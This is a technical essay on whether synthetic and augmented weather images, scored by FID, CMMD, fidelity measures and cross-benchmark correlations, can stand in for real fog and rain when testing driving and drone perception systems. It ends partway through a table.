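A program calculates the features of every image, then the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With $r$ for the real set and $a$ for the augmented one,

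$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_a\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_a-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For a single feature, this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_a)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_a)^2$. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20 in real fog, and 0.45 and 0.15 in computed fog. It then contributes 0.005. If all 2,048 features differed by this much and varied independently, the FID would be about 10.

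FID needs many images to estimate its covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. A set of 500 images can show variation in at most 499 of the 2,048 directions. Two random samples from the same source should score 0, but FID can't be negative, so chance differences between them can only raise the score. Small sets therefore score badly even when nothing is wrong with the images. *TRIG* (2026) notes that the size of this bias also depends on the generator under evaluation.

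The formula is exact only if the features follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, it can understate the true distance but never exceed it. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) compared a single round cluster of points with four clusters around the same centre. They moved the four clusters further apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed, and the formula gave zero every time. Similarly, computed fog that is either thin or thick, but never in between, could match the mean and spread of real fog.

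### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement called CMMD. It takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, and compares them using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This starts from a similarity score for two feature vectors,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad\sigma=10,$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

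$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two different real images and $y$ and $y'$ two different augmented ones. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. CMMD is this number multiplied by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

CMMD doesn't assume a normal distribution. Its estimate is also unbiased, so small samples don't make it too high on average, but they can still put it far from the true value. In *A-BDD*, two groups of real rain images had a CMMD of 0.02, while two groups of real fog images, of which there were only 43, had one of 0.29.

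Jayasumana and colleagues also asked people to compare an image generator's finished pictures with ones it produced when stopped early. Raters preferred the finished pictures in 92.5% of comparisons. The unfinished pictures scored better on FID (18.4 against 21.4, where lower is better), while the finished ones scored better on CMMD (0.72 against 0.95, where lower is also better). Agreement with human raters matters less for testing a detector than for judging an image generator. *A-BDD* argues that augmented images have to produce the same activity in a neural network as real ones, whether or not people like them.

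### What general-purpose features leave out

Both scores depend on which differences the feature network responds to. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, compared two synthetic versions of CIFAR-10, one good enough to train a classifier for real pictures and one not. With features from the DINO networks, the better set was closer to the real pictures in every category. With CLIP features, it was closer in some categories and further away in others. For cats, the distance fell from 1.93 to 0.56 with DINOv3 but rose from 2.30 to 2.35 with CLIP. (They measured these distances after squeezing the features into two dimensions, which can distort them.)

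Neither network was made for road safety. According to *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023), patterns that resemble ImageNet categories strongly influence FID. CLIP was trained on far more kinds of images, but *M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP lacks the specialist knowledge needed for evaluating medical scans. It may have the same limitation with images from a drone's infrared camera.

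Like visual information fidelity, both scores capture small objects poorly. The version of CLIP that Jayasumana and colleagues used takes 336 by 336 pixel images and divides them into 14 by 14 pixel patches. Shrinking a two-megapixel road image to that size leaves the pedestrian 50 m away about 13 pixels tall and 3 wide, small enough to fit into one of the 576 patches.

*Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) makes a related objection, that a single score for the whole set does not measure the number of objects in each image, their sizes or the mix of categories. A developer can calculate these directly from the labels.

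Irrelevant differences can affect the scores too. *TRIG* notes that resizing and compression change Inception's features. If the real fog images are JPEG files and the augmented ones are uncompressed, part of the FID may come from the difference in file format. The developer should process both sets the same way before computing the scores.

### Why a low score does not limit the error

For a test, the important quantity is the difference between the failure rate on augmented fog and the failure rate on real fog. Let $P$ be the distribution of real foggy images with their correct labels, and $A$ the distribution of the augmented ones. Let $E$ be the set of labelled images on which the detector fails. With a loss of 0 or 1, the failure rates are simply $P(E)$ and $A(E)$, so

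$$|A(E)-P(E)|\;\le\;\sup_S|A(S)-P(S)|=\mathrm{TV}(A,P).$$

The right-hand side, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $A$ and $P$ give to any set of images. If this distance were 0.02, any detector that failed on 13% of the augmented images would have a failure rate between 11% and 15% in real fog.

A low FID or CMMD gives no such guarantee. In the four-cluster example, the formula behind FID stays at zero while the two distributions come to overlap hardly at all, so their total variation distance approaches its maximum of 1. For CMMD, imagine that every real image has one feature vector and every augmented image another, at a distance of 0.25. The total variation distance is 1, but

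$$\mathrm{CMMD}=1000\times2\,(1-e^{-0.25^2/200})\approx0.62.$$

By comparison, *A-BDD* reports a CMMD of 0.64 between real clear-weather and real rainy images. Even a score of zero would show only that the features match. The images could still differ in something the features leave out, such as the distant pedestrian, and that difference could cause the detector to fail.

The developer can't solve this by measuring the total variation distance instead. A sorting program can only provide a lower limit for it. If the program correctly separates 80% of an equal mix of real and augmented images, the distance is at least 0.6, but a better program might separate them all. The distance can also greatly overstate how much the detector's failure rate differs between the two sets. Computed fog might always contain a recognizable noise pattern, which makes the distance 1, while the detector is unaffected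 by the pattern and fails equally often on both sets. A high FID may likewise come from a difference that has no effect on the detector.

### A-BDD

A-BDD tests these scores on augmented road images. It takes 1,820 daytime images from BDD100K, shot in clear or overcast weather, and makes 35 versions of each, using seven weather or lighting effects at five strengths. The settings were chosen by eye, not tuned to improve any score. For comparison, the paper also uses 15 more versions made with Albumentations.

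The set closest to real BDD100K rain had an overcast sky, a wet street and drops on the lens, and its FID was 62.0. Real rain compared with real rain scored 60.5 and clear images scored 73.6, so the wet-street set closes almost 90% of the gap between clear weather and rain. But real overcast images without any rain scored 64.9, so only 2.9 points of the improvement might come from the wet street and the drops.

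Even that small difference is uncertain because the sets had different sizes. Each augmented set had 1,820 images, while *A-BDD* had only 629 clear, 563 overcast and 500 rainy real ones. FID tends to fall as sets grow, which favored the augmented images. This may be why images with added sun glare scored as closer to real rainy images than real clear images did.

| Augmented set (strength) | FID to BDD100K rain | FID to ACDC rain | Segmentation score after training |
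|---|---|---|---|
| Wet street and lens drops (4) | 62.0 | 121.3 | 50.7 |
| Sun glare and shadows (2) | 65.3 | 123.9 | 50.8 |
| Rain streaks (2) | 79.1 | 126.0 | 52.1 |
| All rain effects together (5) | 131.6 | 182.0 | 48.4 |
| Albumentations sun (2) | 80.9 | 116.9 | 51.0 |
| Albumentations rain (1) | 84.5 | 129.8 | 51.1 |

The best Albumentations set, which simulated sun, had an FID of 80.9 (lower is better), and the best Albumentations rain set scored 84.5. *A-BDD* presents this as a clear win for its own images, since 27 of its 35 sets scored below 80.9. But all five of its rain-streak sets scored worse than clear-weather images. A likely reason is that many "rainy" images in BDD100K show little more than small puddles, as *A-BDD* notes, so the score favours images that augmentation has hardly changed. If the detector has to work in heavy rain, a low FID to a reference set of light rain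 is a reason for concern.

Closeness to one collection also didn't carry over to another. ACDC is a set of about 4,000 labelled road images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The 35 sets had an average FID of 74 against BDD100K rain and 129 against ACDC rain. Unaltered BDD100K training images were slightly closer to ACDC rain, at 124, and ACDC's own clear-weather images were much closer, at 84. The camera and the streets evidently affect the features more than the weather does. The pedestrian detector's reference set therefore has to come from its own camera, in its own ODD.

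For a second comparison, *A-BDD* trained a classifier on 4,310 photographs from the internet to recognise fog, rain, snow and sun. It was right on 78.5% of the ACDC images. It labelled up to 99% of the images in an A-BDD fog set as fog, compared with at most 43% for any Albumentations set. A-BDD and Albumentations did about equally well for rain and sun glare. The classifier also labelled as fog over 91% of the images with all rain effects at strength 3 or more. *A-BDD* explains that its effects overlap, which is reasonable, but a developer who wanted a rain test would have to investigate the mislabelling. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the fog is thick enough.

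The third experiment tested whether the images help in training. A segmentation model trained on BDD100K had a mean IoU over all categories of 61.4% on BDD100K and 50.7% on ACDC rain. Further training on one set of rain streaks raised the ACDC rain score to 52.1%. Training on the wet-street set that came closest to real BDD100K rain brought no improvement.

The 1.4-point gain is probably overstated. For each of the 50 sets, the team kept whichever of the 30 training rounds scored best on the ACDC rain images, and reported the score on those same images. The team also reports no control model trained for 30 more rounds on the unaltered base images, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

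*A-BDD* concludes that FID can help developers select useful images, because a lower FID to ACDC rain was associated with a better model (a correlation of −0.77 over the 35 sets). That result depends on the eight sets furthest from ACDC rain, which are all dense fog or the strongest mixtures of rain effects. Over the other 27, the correlation is about +0.3, which could be due to chance. FID seems able to identify badly wrong images, but it doesn't help to choose among the plausible ones.

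From these experiments, *A-BDD* derives three pillars for a safety argument based on synthetic images:

- people find that the images resemble the real condition;
- algorithms respond to them as they do to the real condition;
- training with them improves results on real images of the condition.

The third pillar is weaker than it appears, because unrealistic images such as PixMix's fractals can also help in training. None of the pillars requires the developer to compare a fixed model's failure rates on augmented and real images, even though a test result depends on that comparison. Everyone who made A-BDD worked at neurocat, which sells validation tools and so had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

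### Image scores and the errors of driving models

A good image score should at least predict when a driving model will behave as it does on real photographs. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether 13 scores do this. They used 1,064 pairs of simulated and real images for detecting vehicles and 197 pairs for keeping a small model car in its lane. They made the simulated images more realistic with pix2pix and CycleGAN, each at three stages of training, and checked whether images with better scores also led to errors more like those on the real images.

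FID had a correlation of 0.64 with the extra error in lane keeping, but only 0.24 in vehicle detection. Both correlations rest on very few points, because FID gives one number for a whole set of images and each task had only six generators. Scores for single images allow a firmer comparison, but they correlated no better with the error. In lane keeping on images from CycleGAN, the mean squared difference in pixel values rose with the error, as it should, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.45. In vehicle detection on images from pix2pix, the correlation was negative (−0.30 to −0.35), so images with pixel values closer to the real ones tended to have larger errors.

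Lambertenghi and Stocco got the most consistent results from a score they adapted to each task. They trained a segmentation network on the relevant categories and measured only how well it found the vehicles, or the road, in the altered image. The score's correlations with the error always had the expected sign, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.57 for vehicles and from 0.31 to 0.44 for lane keeping. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in the error. A version that averaged over all categories, including the sky, was much weaker. For the pedestrian detector, this suggests measuring closeness on the pedestrians instead of on the whole image.

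### Levels of fidelity

A more direct approach is to run the system under test on a real image and its synthetic counterpart and compare what happens at each stage. Cheng and colleagues (2024) distinguished four levels of fidelity, and *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) added a fifth, decisive-feature fidelity.

| Level | What the developer compares | What can go unnoticed |
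|---|---|---|
| Input | pixels or general appearance | a slight difference that changes the detector's answer |
| Latent-feature | activity in selected layers of the detector | an important difference among many unimportant ones |
| Output | the predicted boxes | the same boxes for different reasons |
| Safety-aware | only the outputs that affect the vehicle's safety | the same safe decision for different reasons |
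| Decisive-feature | the parts of the image that determine the answer | errors in the method that finds those parts |

Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in real fog and finds the same person in computed fog, but with the box two pixels further left. This slightly reduces output fidelity but not safety-aware fidelity, because the car would brake in both cases. If the detector misses a person on the road in only one of the images, fidelity fails at both levels.

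Formally, a synthetic image $x_s$ has output fidelity if some real image $x_r$ of the same scenario gives nearly the same output:

$$D_{\mathrm{out}}(f(x_s),f(x_r))\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

The other levels replace the output with pixels, internal activity or decisive features. A computed image needs to match only one real image to pass, so a thousand of them could all pass by matching the same easy photograph. The definition is therefore suitable for judging single images, but a set of images that pass isn't necessarily representative.

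### Decisive-feature fidelity

Safaei and colleagues give the example of a driving system that turns left in both the real and the synthetic image, but does so because of a pedestrian in the real one and a road sign in the synthetic one. The outputs agree only by accident and may differ in the next scene.

To find the decisive parts of an image, their first study searches for the smallest area that a program has to repaint to change the system's decision. An extended study, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, changes individual pixels instead. Starting from the image $x$, a program looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

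$$\bigl(s(x')-s(x)-\delta\bigr)^2+w\,\overline{|x'-x|}+\lambda V(x').$$

Here $s$ summarises the system's output in one number, such as the steering value, and $\delta$ is a required shift of 0.1 up or down. The second term keeps the average pixel change small, and $V$ penalises rough, speckled changes. The amount of change at each pixel forms a map $M$ of the evidence. The program averages the map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compares the real and synthetic versions:

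$$\mathrm{DFF}=\frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\bigl(M_p(x_r)-M_p(x_s)\bigr)^2.$$

Despite its name, DFF is a distance, so lower values are better. One map takes about a second on a data-centre graphics processor.

Both studies used KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of KITTI's real drives frame by frame in computer graphics. They tested a steering network and the two halves of a road-segmentation network, one for drivable area and one for lane lines. The first study had 2,126 image pairs. For one pair, adjusting the image generator to match the drivable-area output cut the output error by 74% but increased the distance between the evidence maps by 16%.

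The extended study trained ten ControlNet generators and compared their images with the real ones for 96 pairs from three drives. If output agreement were a good guide to agreement in the evidence, the rank correlation between output agreement and DFF would be close to −1. The last column shows how closely the extended study's results agreed with those of a second explanation method.

| System under test | Correlation, first study | Correlation, extended study (95% interval) | Agreement of two explanation methods |
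|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.21 | +0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.09 | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | +0.13 | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | 0.11 |

The correlations are weak, and two of the three change sign between the studies. On 60 pairs from two further drives, all three were close to zero. Appearance was no more predictive for steering or lane lines. For drivable area, however, images with a more accurate appearance tended to have more similar evidence on those two drives, with a correlation of −0.41.

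Safaei and colleagues conclude that neither appearance nor output can replace a check of the evidence. But the weak correlations could also come from random measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero, and two ways of measuring the evidence hardly agree for steering and lane lines. Only the drivable-area result is largely free of this problem.

The generated images also matched the real ones poorly. For the baseline generator, the drivable areas that the network found in the real and generated images had an average IoU of 0.38. An ordinary output check would reject most such images, so the benchmark is less informative about images that would pass.

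The study also counted the cases that such a check is most likely to miss, in which the image and output looked good but the evidence differed. It found 426 among 2,880, or 14.8%, which is only slightly more than the 13.5% expected by chance if the two properties were unrelated. These cases are still worth inspecting.

In the first study, adjusting the generator with DFF reduced the distance on held-out images for all three systems, by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. In the extended study, none of the nine specially trained generators was significantly better than the baseline. The first study adjusted a few settings, such as guidance strength and contrast, while the extended study retrained the generator's weights and used a stricter comparison. Because the tuning method and the comparison both changed, the cause of the different result is unknown. With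 96 pairs, a small improvement could also have gone undetected.

Three of the nine generators, the ones trained to match steering, produced visibly broken images. One of these three had the best average score of all ten for lane lines on a variant of DFF that groups the evidence by object category, so a developer who ranked generators by that score alone would have chosen it.

### How far to trust the explanations

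Decisive-feature fidelity depends on the method used to find the decisive features. To test their method, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network. One learned to steer by a small patch in the top left corner of the picture, whose brightness indicated the correct angle, while the other kept using the road. They then set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. The first copy's evidence map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as an even spread would, and it was about twice as far from the original network's map as the second copy's map was. The method can therefore detect a system that is right for the wrong reason, at least when the false clue is far from the road. A similar trial with the segmentation networks did not work.

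A second check replaced the steering network's trained weights with random numbers. An explanation of what the network has learned should then change completely, but the new map still had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the old one. Part of the map evidently reflects the picture, regardless of what the network has learned.

The comparison of two explanation methods raises the most doubt. For steering and lane lines, the methods largely disagree about which image pairs have different evidence, and nobody knows which is right. Safaei and colleagues therefore use DFF to screen a whole set of images and don't rely on it to rank generators. They treat a high distance as a reason to inspect an image, but a low one doesn't show that the image is safe to rely on.

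The map's coarse grid limits its use for pedestrians. In a two-megapixel image, each cell is 120 pixels wide and about 68 tall, and the pedestrian 50 m away fills 8% of one cell. The map might look the same if the detector were responding to the lamp post next to this person.

The importance of the evidence a detector relies on is also debatable when measuring a failure rate. If the detector succeeds on both images or fails on both in every pair, its failure rates on real and computed fog are equal for those pairs, whatever evidence it used. The evidence becomes important when the developer wants to extend the result to other streets and other fog, where an accidental agreement may not hold.

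The main obstacle with augmented images is finding real images to pair them with. A computed foggy image should be compared with a photograph of the same scene in real fog, not with the clear base image, and the developer usually has no such photograph. Safaei and colleagues designed DFF for simulations that copy a real scene. When a tester deliberately changes the weather, they suggest checking that the evidence stays within an acceptable range instead of checking that it matches one particular photograph. ACDC partly solves the pairing problem because it includes a fair-weather image of the same place for each bad-weather image. A developer could add computed fog to the fair-weather image and compare the result with the real foggy one, although the cars and pedestrians will have moved. For the pedestrian detector, using a fixed camera and a few mannequins would avoid that problem.

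## Whether results on augmented images hold on real images

Suppose a developer runs several versions of the pedestrian detector on computed fog, and one of them misses the fewest people. The developer might want to claim any of three things about real fog:

- the same version is also the best in real fog;
- across all versions, the scores in computed and real fog rise and fall together;
- each version misses the same share of people in both.

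If each version of a system has the same miss rate on augmented images as on real ones, the same version is best on both sets and the scores correlate perfectly. But the miss rates can differ even when the same version is best on both sets or the scores are highly correlated. A small feature distance between the two sets of images doesn't guarantee any of the three.

### What a correlation leaves open

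Five invented detectors have these miss rates:

| Detector | Computed fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 10% |
| B | 5% | 14% |
| C | 6% | 16% |
| D | 8% | 20% |
| E | 12% | 28% |

Each detector's miss rate in real fog is twice its rate in computed fog plus 4 percentage points. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line, is therefore exactly 1. Detector A misses the fewest people in both kinds of fog. But every detector misses at least 2.3 times as many people in real fog as in computed fog. If the safety limit were a 9% miss rate, four detectors would pass in computed fog and none would pass in real fog.

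The correlation can't reveal this error because its formula subtracts each set's average and divides by each set's spread:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Adding 4 points to every rate, or doubling every rate, leaves $r$ unchanged.

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the real miss rates scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. For widely differing models, the rates predicted by the line might have a standard deviation of 6 points, which gives a correlation of $6/\sqrt{6^2+3^2}\approx0.89$. For successive versions of one detector, that standard deviation might be only 1 point, and the correlation drops to $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\approx0.32$, although the fog is the same. A high correlation across very different models is therefore weak support for using augmented images to choose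 between two similar ones.

If scores are roughly normally distributed and have correlation $r$ between the two tests, the chance that the tests rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders is $\arccos(r)/\pi$. This chance is 50% when $r=0$ and still 14% when $r=0.9$.

### Synthetic corruptions and real bad weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, measured such correlations for road scenes. They took 26 segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and calculated each model's mean IoU on synthetic and real images. They made the synthetic images by applying the fifteen common corruptions of ImageNet-C to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, using only severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The real images, from ACDC, show fog, rain, snow and night.

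The correlations in the table are theirs. The last two columns follow from these correlations if the models are independent and their scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Synthetic corruption | Real images | Correlation | 95% interval | Pairs of models that swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average of all fifteen | all of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 23% |
| snow | snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 17% |
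| frost | fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 26% |
| fog | fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 39% |
| brightness | night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 41% |

Many of the models are close relatives, such as six sizes of one architecture, so the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones and that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" for images of such conditions. The average result gives this some support. Someone using only synthetic corruptions to choose between two very different segmentation models would pick the right one about three times in four, and more often for snow.

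For fog and night, the conclusion doesn't hold. The test would order about three in five pairs correctly, compared with one in two by guessing, and the intervals for both correlations include zero. The paper calls these two correlations weak and says elsewhere that the proxy is good for "relative analysis". Rain has no counterpart among the fifteen corruptions. Because the paper argues only from correlations, it gives no grounds for assuming that a model's error rate is the same on synthetic and real weather.

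The weak results may be due to how the benchmark simulates these conditions. Its brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it is an odd substitute for night. Its fog is a random cloud pattern that does not vary with distance. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes the weather effects in such benchmarks as simplified approximations with fixed settings, unlike the physical simulations common in driving research. A correlation of 0.349 is therefore evidence against this particular fog simulation. Fog computed from a depth map and a measured visibility might do better, but Agnihotri and colleagues leave corruptions that use depth to future work.

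Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, which is harder to explain. The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent photograph of frost over the picture, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this may affect models much as fog does. The two intervals overlap, so the difference could also be due to chance. If the difference is real, a tester who picks a transformation by its name may pick the worse predictor. Even then, frost and fog may make models fail for different reasons. For this reason, *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, keeps separate tests for corruptions that produce similar model rankings.

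The comparison also confounds weather with location. The synthetic images show Cityscapes streets, which resemble the training data, while the ACDC images show other streets. A model that performs poorly on unfamiliar streets would score lower on ACDC in any weather. Adding the corruptions to ACDC's fair-weather photographs would remove most of the difference in location.

### Good models do well on almost everything

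Models' scores on synthetic and real fog can correlate even if the two kinds of fog have nothing in common, because a model that is better in clear weather is usually better in other conditions too. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a pair of benchmarks from the same group, reports a strong positive correlation between scores on unaltered and corrupted images, for both segmentation and detection.

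The partial correlation shows what remains after removing this shared cause. With $a$ for the synthetic score, $b$ for the real one and $z$ for the clear-weather score,

$$r_{ab\cdot z}=\frac{r_{ab}-r_{az}\,r_{bz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{az}^2)(1-r_{bz}^2)}}.$$

Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well clear-weather scores predict ACDC scores, so their paper doesn't show how much the corruptions add to that prediction. If clear-weather scores had a hypothetical correlation of 0.85 with both the synthetic and the real scores, general quality alone would produce a correlation of $0.85^2\approx0.72$ between synthetic and real scores. The observed 0.759 would then leave a partial correlation of only 0.13.

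Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. They distinguish synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, from natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs collected in a different way. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set that some of the team had helped to collect. Among 78 standard models, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

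Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model $f$ exceeds the accuracy that its ordinary score would lead one to expect. They call this effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the trend among standard models. If models with 80% accuracy in clear weather typically reach 60% in fog, one that reaches 63% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

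With this correction, robustness to synthetic shifts was only weakly linked to robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which search for tiny pixel changes that fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not make models much more robust to the newly collected photographs.

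The natural shifts behind the 0.24 figure were new photographs, video frames and objects in unusual settings, not bad weather. The figure is therefore compatible with the 0.867 for snow, where the synthetic and real images at least both show snow. But it contradicts the idea that resistance to a mixed set of corruptions carries over to any new photograph. The models also date from 2020 or earlier.

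Every such comparison for the pedestrian detector should therefore include clear weather. If the miss rate in clear weather predicts the miss rate in real fog as accurately as the miss rate in computed fog does, testing in computed fog doesn't help choose between versions.

### Detection and stereo vision

Evidence from segmentation doesn't automatically apply to a pedestrian detector, which returns bounding boxes. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a match between real and synthetic corruptions only for segmentation, and states that its detection half contains no real bad-weather images.

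That gap makes one result in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* hard to interpret. The detectors failed almost completely on fog and two kinds of motion blur, all of which take depth into account. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* keeps these corruptions in the score because they are "very realistic" and attributes the failures to poor generalisation. The corruptions could also have made the objects unrecognisable. Testing the detectors on real foggy photographs with labelled objects, or having people check whether the objects are still recognisable in the corrupted images, would settle the question.

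*DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) applies the ACDC result to stereo vision. A stereo program finds the same point in images from two side-by-side cameras and calculates its distance from the disparity, the shift between the two positions. No labelled set of real bad-weather images exists for this task, and ACDC's images come from a single camera. *DISPBENCH* cites the ACDC correlations for segmentation as proof that the common corruptions can substitute for real conditions. That is an assumption, and the correlation of 0.349 for fog is weak support for it.

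Results with artificial fog may also not hold in real fog when a system uses stereo vision. Real fog fades each object according to its distance, which affects both pictures in nearly the same way. If the augmentation program draws the same cloud pattern at the same pixels in both pictures, the pattern looks infinitely far away because it doesn't shift between them. If it draws a different pattern in each picture, the texture in one has no match in the other. Either could confuse a stereo program in a way that uniform fog would not.

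STTR, a newer network, was more accurate than two older ones on clean images but, surprisingly, did worse in synthetic snow, frost and fog. *DISPBENCH* calls this alarming, but the concern depends on the assumption that the result holds on real images. Most of the evidence comes from FlyingThings3D, a set of computer-generated scenes in which chairs, cars and other objects fly through space, and *DISPBENCH* says that corruptions on such scenes don't represent real ones. The result is therefore a good reason to test STTR in real fog, but it isn't enough to justify rejecting the network.

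### Two tests on drone images

Zhi and colleagues asked only whether a buyer would choose the same model using a synthetic test as using a real one. The choice was the same in one of their two cases and different in the other.

The first concerned debris on roads. The team made augmented images by adding debris to real drone frames with an image editor, Nano Banana Pro. An AI model and then a human reviewer rejected bad images, and people drew all the bounding boxes by hand. The augmented set had 200 images with 1,101 objects, and the real set had 76 images with 417 objects. Four systems that accept written instructions searched both sets. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms as $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. The shares of missed objects in the table are calculated from the published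 counts.

| System | F1, real / augmented | Objects missed, real / augmented | False alarms per image, real / augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 / 0.667 | 38% / 39% | 0.26 / 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 / 0.443 | 52% / 58% | 1.55 / 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 / 0.395 | 63% / 64% | 0.38 / 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 / 0.262 | 59% / 57% | 1.91 / 10.24 |

The four systems rank in the same order by F1 on both sets, and the correlation across them is 0.98, but each system scores 0.076 to 0.205 lower on the augmented images than on the real ones. These real results follow the same pattern as the invented table.

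To gauge the effect of chance, Zhi and colleagues randomly resampled the images 10,000 times. Gemini ranked first every time on both the real and augmented sets, but the order of the other three models was uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly drew just 76 images from the augmented set, Gemini still always ranked first, but the full ranking matched the one from real images in only 71% of draws.

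The share of missed objects was similar on augmented and real images, differing by 1 to 6 percentage points, though 76 real images are too few to rule out a larger difference. False alarms were 1.7 to 6.6 times as frequent on the augmented images, which a comparison of misses alone would not have shown. The editor may have left marks that look like debris, or the annotators may have overlooked some of the debris it added.

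In the second case, Zhi and colleagues tested four conventional detectors on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and on 446 synthetic images made for a company. They had no access to the details of how the synthetic images were made. They scored the detectors by average precision (AP), which summarises detection quality from 0 to 100.

| Detector | AP, real | AP, synthetic | Rank, real | Rank, synthetic |
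|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 | 1 | 4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 | 2 | 1 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 | 3 | 2 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 | 4 | 3 |

Of the four detectors, Faster R-CNN ranked first on real images but last on synthetic ones. The other three kept the same order. Only 2.2 points separated first from last on real images, and Zhi and colleagues did not calculate the uncertainty for this comparison, so some of the order on real images may be due to chance.

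The comparison is also uneven because the VisDrone images show general traffic, while the synthetic ones show fires, illegal fishing, illegal parking, water rescue and street vending. Even on real photographs of those scenes, the detectors might rank differently than on VisDrone. The case therefore shows that the best model can differ between two test sets with the same object categories, but it doesn't show that the appearance of the synthetic images caused the difference.

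Zhi and colleagues compared the synthetic images from the earlier audit, in which the water-rescue scenes had almost no small objects, with 194 real images from the same five tasks. Small objects were also rare in the synthetic fishing images (0.78% of objects) and parking images (1.05%), but made up a quarter of the objects in the real ones. The synthetic images had more objects per image than the real ones for fire and street vending, fewer for parking, and about the same number (5.5) for debris.

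Larger objects could explain why all four detectors scored higher on the synthetic images, but Zhi and colleagues don't claim that they caused the reversal. A tester could check by scoring small, medium and large objects separately. If the detectors rank in the same order on real and synthetic images within each size group, the mix of sizes caused the reversal, and the tester can correct for it by weighting the groups.

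Showing that augmented images match real ones in measured appearance is a weaker result than showing that models perform similarly on both. *CrowdCC* adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until two measurements of each one's appearance are within the range found in real weather photographs. It states that this doesn't check whether models would rank the same in real weather.

### Predicting which images will fail

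A synthetic test can also help in choosing images for a real test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 44 classifiers, including recent ones, in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had rephotographed from a screen in 54 conditions and from prints in 162. Each real photograph shows the same picture as its synthetic counterpart, whereas the streets changed in the ACDC comparison.

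Wei and colleagues applied nine corruptions at two severities to each picture and averaged the probability the classifier gave to the correct category. Among the pictures the classifier had recognised in their original form, they ranked those with the lowest averages as the riskiest. A random fifth of the pictures would contain 20% of the failures.

| Riskiest fifth chosen by | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
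|---|---|---|
| probability under corruption | 67% | 45% |
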